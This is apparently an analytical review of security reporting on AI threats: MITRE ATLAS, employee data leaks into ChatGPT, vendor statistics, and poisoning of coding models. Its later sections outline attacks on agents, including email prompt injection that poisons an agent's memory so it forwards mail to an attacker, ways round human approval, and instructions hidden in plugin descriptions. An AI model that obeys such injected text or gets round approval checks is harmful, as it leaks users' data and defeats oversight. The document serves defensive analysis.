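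MITRE renamed the Threat Matrix ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), it had 30 techniques and 15 case studies at the time. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques for that November. MITRE also renamed some techniques, such as "LLM Plugin Compromise", which became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported that MITRE had begun to update ATLAS monthly.

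### Do attackers have easier routes?

Clancy's remark about squirrels was an early version of a claim that Lemos's sources kept making. In Dark Reading's *Machine Learning in 2022*, Saxe, by then chief scientist at the security company Sophos, told Lemos that attackers wouldn't bother with "James Bond types of attacks" while much simpler ones still worked. He made an exception for robots and self-driving cars, where fooling the software has physical consequences. In the 2024 story, Daryan Dehghanpisheh of Protect AI said that anyone who wanted to trick a model or steal from it had "a whole lot of easier ways", such as finding a company's AI engineers on LinkedIn and deceiving them. His remark is more believable because Protect AI sold security for AI systems, and he was playing down the threat it made its money from.

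The early evidence supported their relaxed view. Researchers or testers were behind eight of the 11 incidents on MITRE's case studies page. The other three were Tay, a flood of altered ransomware samples that misled antivirus vendors, and the use of a fake camera feed to get past face recognition. But CSET's *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University, warned that code for attacking ML had already spread widely and that defences were struggling to keep up.

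By 2025 the evidence was more mixed. That year MITRE began to grade each ATLAS technique as "feasible" if it had worked in research, "demonstrated" if it had worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker had used it. Attackers had already used some of the techniques. NIST's 2025 taxonomy also stated that attacks had succeeded under real-world conditions and that their impacts were increasing steadily. However, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy list methods but don't show how often attackers choose them over phishing emails.

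ATT&CK now also covers AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), from October, lists new AI-focused techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. That campaign fits Saxe's 2022 prediction to Lemos that criminals would use AI before they attacked it, although he expected them to start with fake text and faces.

Agents are a bigger problem for the claim. Saxe and Dehghanpisheh were comparing a difficult technical attack on a model with an easy deception of a person. An agent that reads email and can open files may be about as easy to deceive as a person, since a prompt injection is only text and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. MITRE (2026) investigated threats to one such agent, the open-source OpenClaw, and looked for the techniques that attackers depend on most. OpenClaw can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. Most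 attackers probably still have easier options than attacking a company's ML model. But where the company has given an LLM access to its data, the LLM may be the easier option. Lemos's later stories about leaks through ChatGPT and poisoned coding assistants are mostly about such systems.

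## Reporting on language models at work, 2023 to 2026

### Company data in ChatGPT

In early 2023, many companies' first security worry about ChatGPT was that their employees had begun pasting work documents into it, and the companies didn't know where the text might end up. Lemos covered the problem in Dark Reading's *Employees Are Feeding Sensitive Biz Data to ChatGPT, Raising Security Fears*. The story was out by 9 March 2023, when eDiscovery Today published *Employees Are Feeding Sensitive Data to ChatGPT*, a blog post that credits Lemos and reuses much of the text.

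The main figure came from Cyberhaven, which sells software to stop sensitive data from leaving its clients' computers. The company had "detected and blocked" attempts by 4.2 percent of the 1.6 million workers at its client companies, or about 67,000 people, to enter data into ChatGPT. The data included client information, source code and regulated material. One executive pasted in the firm's 2023 strategy document and asked for a slide presentation. A doctor entered a patient's name and medical condition to have ChatGPT write a letter to an insurance company.

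The headline doesn't match that figure. "Feeding" data to ChatGPT implies that the data got there, as does the line under the headline, which states that more than 4 percent of employees "have put" sensitive data into the model. But data that Cyberhaven blocked never reached ChatGPT. Lemos described the figure accurately in the story itself, and reporters often don't write their own headlines. The looser wording may have started with Cyberhaven. The web address of its *Sensitive Enterprise Data Is Flowing Into AI Tools at Scale* (2026) is left over from the 2023 finding and still includes the words "workers have pasted company data into ChatGPT". The count of blocked attempts is still useful, because workers at companies without such software were probably making the same attempts with nothing to stop them.

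Security Affairs' *The risk of pasting confidential company data into ChatGPT* gave other Cyberhaven figures, also for 1.6 million workers, of whom 5.6 percent had used ChatGPT at work and 4.9 percent had given it company data. So nearly nine in ten of those who had used it at work had given it company data. The percentages in early 2023 were low mostly because few people were using ChatGPT at work yet.

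Howard Ting, Cyberhaven's chief executive, told Lemos that less than 1 percent of workers caused 80 percent of the incidents. That is fewer than 16,000 people, or under a quarter of those whose requests Cyberhaven blocked. Lemos called this good news because a company could train a small group. Ting thought the training worked best when someone was trying to paste something, and training people at that moment requires software like Cyberhaven's. Cyberhaven's ideal customer is a company that is worried about ChatGPT but can't ban it, and Ting said that clients' boards wouldn't allow a ban for fear of falling behind competitors.

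Lemos showed that the worry went beyond one vendor. JPMorgan had restricted ChatGPT, and Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart had warned their employees about it. But nobody in the story questioned Cyberhaven's numbers or the size of the risk. The only other person who spoke to Dark Reading was a compliance manager at the transcription service Otter.ai, who defended its handling of recordings. Lemos took a lawyer's warning about legal risk from a published column.

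### Getting the data back out

A document pasted into ChatGPT could leak in the way Lemos described only if OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, trained a later model on it, the model memorised the text, and an outsider retrieved it by training data extraction. Extraction can work because a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data, and it sometimes learns a passage well enough to repeat it word for word.

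"The risk is not theoretical," Lemos wrote, and cited a June 2021 paper by a dozen researchers from Apple, Google, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere. They had recovered exact passages and personal information from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They also found that a model could memorise text that appeared in only one document. This matters for company secrets, which an employee might paste just once. Lemos used the term correctly here, unlike in his 2020 story about the Threat Matrix.

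The study is good evidence that models memorise text and that attackers can extract it. But GPT-2 learned from web pages, not from its users' conversations, so the study can't show whether OpenAI was training on what employees typed. Lemos was careful to say that AI services "could be" absorbing the data, and that someone might retrieve it if the service lacked proper security. Security Affairs, however, stated as fact that ChatGPT used the data to build its knowledge base.

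The story's last piece of evidence is weak. Lemos wrote that OpenAI was limiting the model's access to sensitive data, and gave the example of a question about Apple's strategy for 2023, to which ChatGPT replied that it had no access to Apple's confidential information. A stock refusal like this restricts the model's answers but not its training data, and Apple's plans were probably never in that data. A proper test would be to paste in an invented secret, wait for the next model and try to get the secret back, which no reporter could do on a news deadline.

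### LayerX's 77 percent

The best-known finding in LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025), that 77 percent of employees paste data into generative AI tools, looks like a much more alarming follow-up to Cyberhaven's. LayerX sells a browser extension that monitors what employees do online, and it drew its figures from its customers' browsers.

LayerX's 77 percent figure covers people who pasted any data into an AI tool, including a clumsy sentence they wanted to improve. Of those people, 22 percent included personal information or payment card details. The 77 percent can't be a share of all employees, as LayerX worded it, because LayerX also found that only 45 percent of employees used AI tools. It is most likely a share of those who did. If so, about 35 percent of all employees pasted something into an AI tool, and about 8 percent pasted personal or card data.

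Press reports differed on all of this. A news story excerpted in Briefly's *Employees regularly paste company secrets into ChatGPT* applied the 77 percent to AI users, which is the reading that fits LayerX's other numbers. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025) said that 77 percent of employees pasted "sensitive company data", which is wrong about both the people and the data. Underhill's article (2025) was headlined *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds*, but it said that 77 percent was ChatGPT's share of all visits to language models and that only about 18 percent of employees pasted anything. Underhill may have used a different set of LayerX's numbers.

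LayerX deserves some of the blame, because it was careless about what its percentages measured. In one place, it said that 62 percent of employees paste personal or card data into chat apps such as Slack. In another, it said that 62 percent of pastes contain such data. The second version must be closer to the truth, since LayerX also reported that only about 15 percent of users paste anything into chat apps.

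Cyberhaven's 4.2 percent in 2023 and LayerX's 77 percent in 2025 measure different things, so they don't show how much leaks grew. Cyberhaven reported the share of all workers whose attempts to share sensitive data it had blocked. LayerX reported the share of users, probably AI users, who had pasted anything. LayerX's closest equivalent to the 4.2 percent is the 8 percent above, but that figure leaves out source code and strategy documents, which Cyberhaven included. The companies also have different customers.

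In February 2026 Cyberhaven reported that 39.7 percent of interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data, but a few heavy users could account for much of that share. LayerX and Cyberhaven also got very different results when they measured nearly the same thing. LayerX found that 67 percent of ChatGPT use went through accounts the employer didn't manage, while Cyberhaven found that 32.3 percent went through personal accounts. Employees are almost certainly giving AI tools far more company data than in early 2023, because so many more of them use the tools, but the vendors' percentages can't show how much the amount has grown.

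### Poisoned coding assistants

Programmers have adopted these tools especially quickly. According to Cyberhaven, the share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from about 20 percent to 49.5 percent during 2025. A coding assistant can leak the code a programmer gives it. It can also return code with a vulnerability that an attacker may have deliberately caused.

Dark Reading covered research on a code-poisoning attack called CodeBreaker in August 2024. It is not certain that Lemos wrote the story. Anvilogic's *How CodeBreaker Compromises AI Systems with Stealthy Code Poisoning* (2024), a security company's summary, credits Dark Reading without naming the reporter.

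CodeBreaker is a form of data poisoning. Companies often train a coding model further on additional code, and an attacker can plant bad examples in it. In earlier versions of the attack, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, researchers hid the harmful material in comments, the notes programmers leave for each other. CodeBreaker puts it in the working code and uses another language model, such as GPT-4, to disguise it. The disguised code does the same thing, but tools that scan code for vulnerabilities are more likely to miss it. They may miss the flaw again when the trained assistant suggests similar code to a programmer.

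This weakens the obvious defence, which is to scan everything. Anvilogic advised checking where training data comes from and having people review the assistant's suggestions for security as well as function. In *Subverting LLM Coders*, Schneier (2024) called CodeBreaker a "clever attack" and another sign of the need for AI that people can trust. The evidence comes from experiments and user studies, which show that the attack can work but not that criminals have used it.

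A poisoned model usually behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could get a particular word or phrase into the programmer's request. The attack in *Poison with Style* (2026) uses the programmer's own coding style as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the request. In tests on Python code, poisoned models produced one type of vulnerability 95 percent of the time when the style matched. They still did well on standard coding tests, so a company that checked only a model's ability would not notice the poisoning. The method needs a special two-step training process, so it is probably more useful to someone who can publish a doctored model than to someone who can only slip examples into another company's data.

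### Agents that take orders from an email

An AI agent with access to a company's email and files can send data out without anyone deciding to send it, whereas an employee who pastes a document into ChatGPT has made that decision. Lemos (2025), in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, a Dark Reading story from 7 May, reported on a list of ways such agents can fail. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, had published the list two weeks earlier.

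The clearest example in the story involves an agent that reads email and acts on it. An attacker sends a message containing a command to change the agent's memory. The agent can't reliably tell a command in an email from one given by its user, so it may obey. If it does, the altered memory later causes it to forward messages on a certain subject to the attacker.

The attack combines two of Microsoft's failure types. The first is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The second is memory poisoning, which lets one successful email keep causing harm long after the agent has dealt with it. Lemos didn't report how often the attack succeeded in Microsoft's tests, though he made clear that it applied to agents nobody had hardened against it.

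Pete Bryan of the red team told Lemos that these two were among the most immediate problems, along with agent compromise, in which an attacker takes over the agent, and human-in-the-loop bypass, in which an agent acts without the human approval it is supposed to get. Lemos stressed in his headline and opening that Microsoft had found ten new kinds of failure, but of Bryan's four, Microsoft classed only agent compromise as new. The other three were known problems that agents make worse, so a company that focused on the new failures in the story could have prepared for the wrong things.

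Bryan was the only person Lemos interviewed, and the story includes no critic from outside Microsoft. Microsoft sells agents as well as security software, and the story mentions two of its testing tools, one without identifying it as Microsoft's. Lemos did mildly criticize the industry, describing the tone of technologists and AI firms as "near-hyperbolic" and noting that the consulting firm McKinsey had barely mentioned the risks of agents in a report promoting them.

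Lemos wrote that the ten kinds of failure "exist", a stronger claim than Microsoft's evidence supported, because many of the entries were informed predictions. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) had called the list a first iteration. Microsoft later described that version as largely forward-looking, based on interviews, analysis of possible threats and some early experience.

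### A year of attacks on agents

Microsoft then spent a year testing the predictions on agents already in use. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) reported that some had held up and others had proved false, but did not identify the false ones. Bryan's priorities look good in hindsight. The testers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other failure. Prompt injection through outside content was their most reliable way in, and they often combined it with memory poisoning.

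The result on human approval is the most worrying, because companies tend to rely on approval when they don't fully trust an agent. Testers sent people so many approval requests that they stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, a message from outside led to a serious result, such as stolen data, and the only thing anyone had done was start the agent. Microsoft now advises companies to generate approval requests from the action the agent is about to take, because a compromised agent may describe its actions misleadingly.

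Microsoft added seven categories to the list. One covers agents that work by looking at a screen, which can pick up instructions in text too small for a person to notice. Another covers plugins, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An attacker can put instructions for the agent in a plugin's ordinary-language description. The plugin's code may be harmless, so a scanner that checks only code would find nothing wrong.

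Some of Microsoft's evidence for the additions came from outside its own tests. After the release of OpenClaw in January 2026, people found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole passwords. Software built on the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to other tools, received 99 CVE identifiers in 2025. These figures show that the weaknesses are real and that criminals are trying to exploit them, but not how many companies have lost data this way. Microsoft described its testers' success only in phrases such as "very high frequency" and gave no rates that outsiders could compare from year to year.
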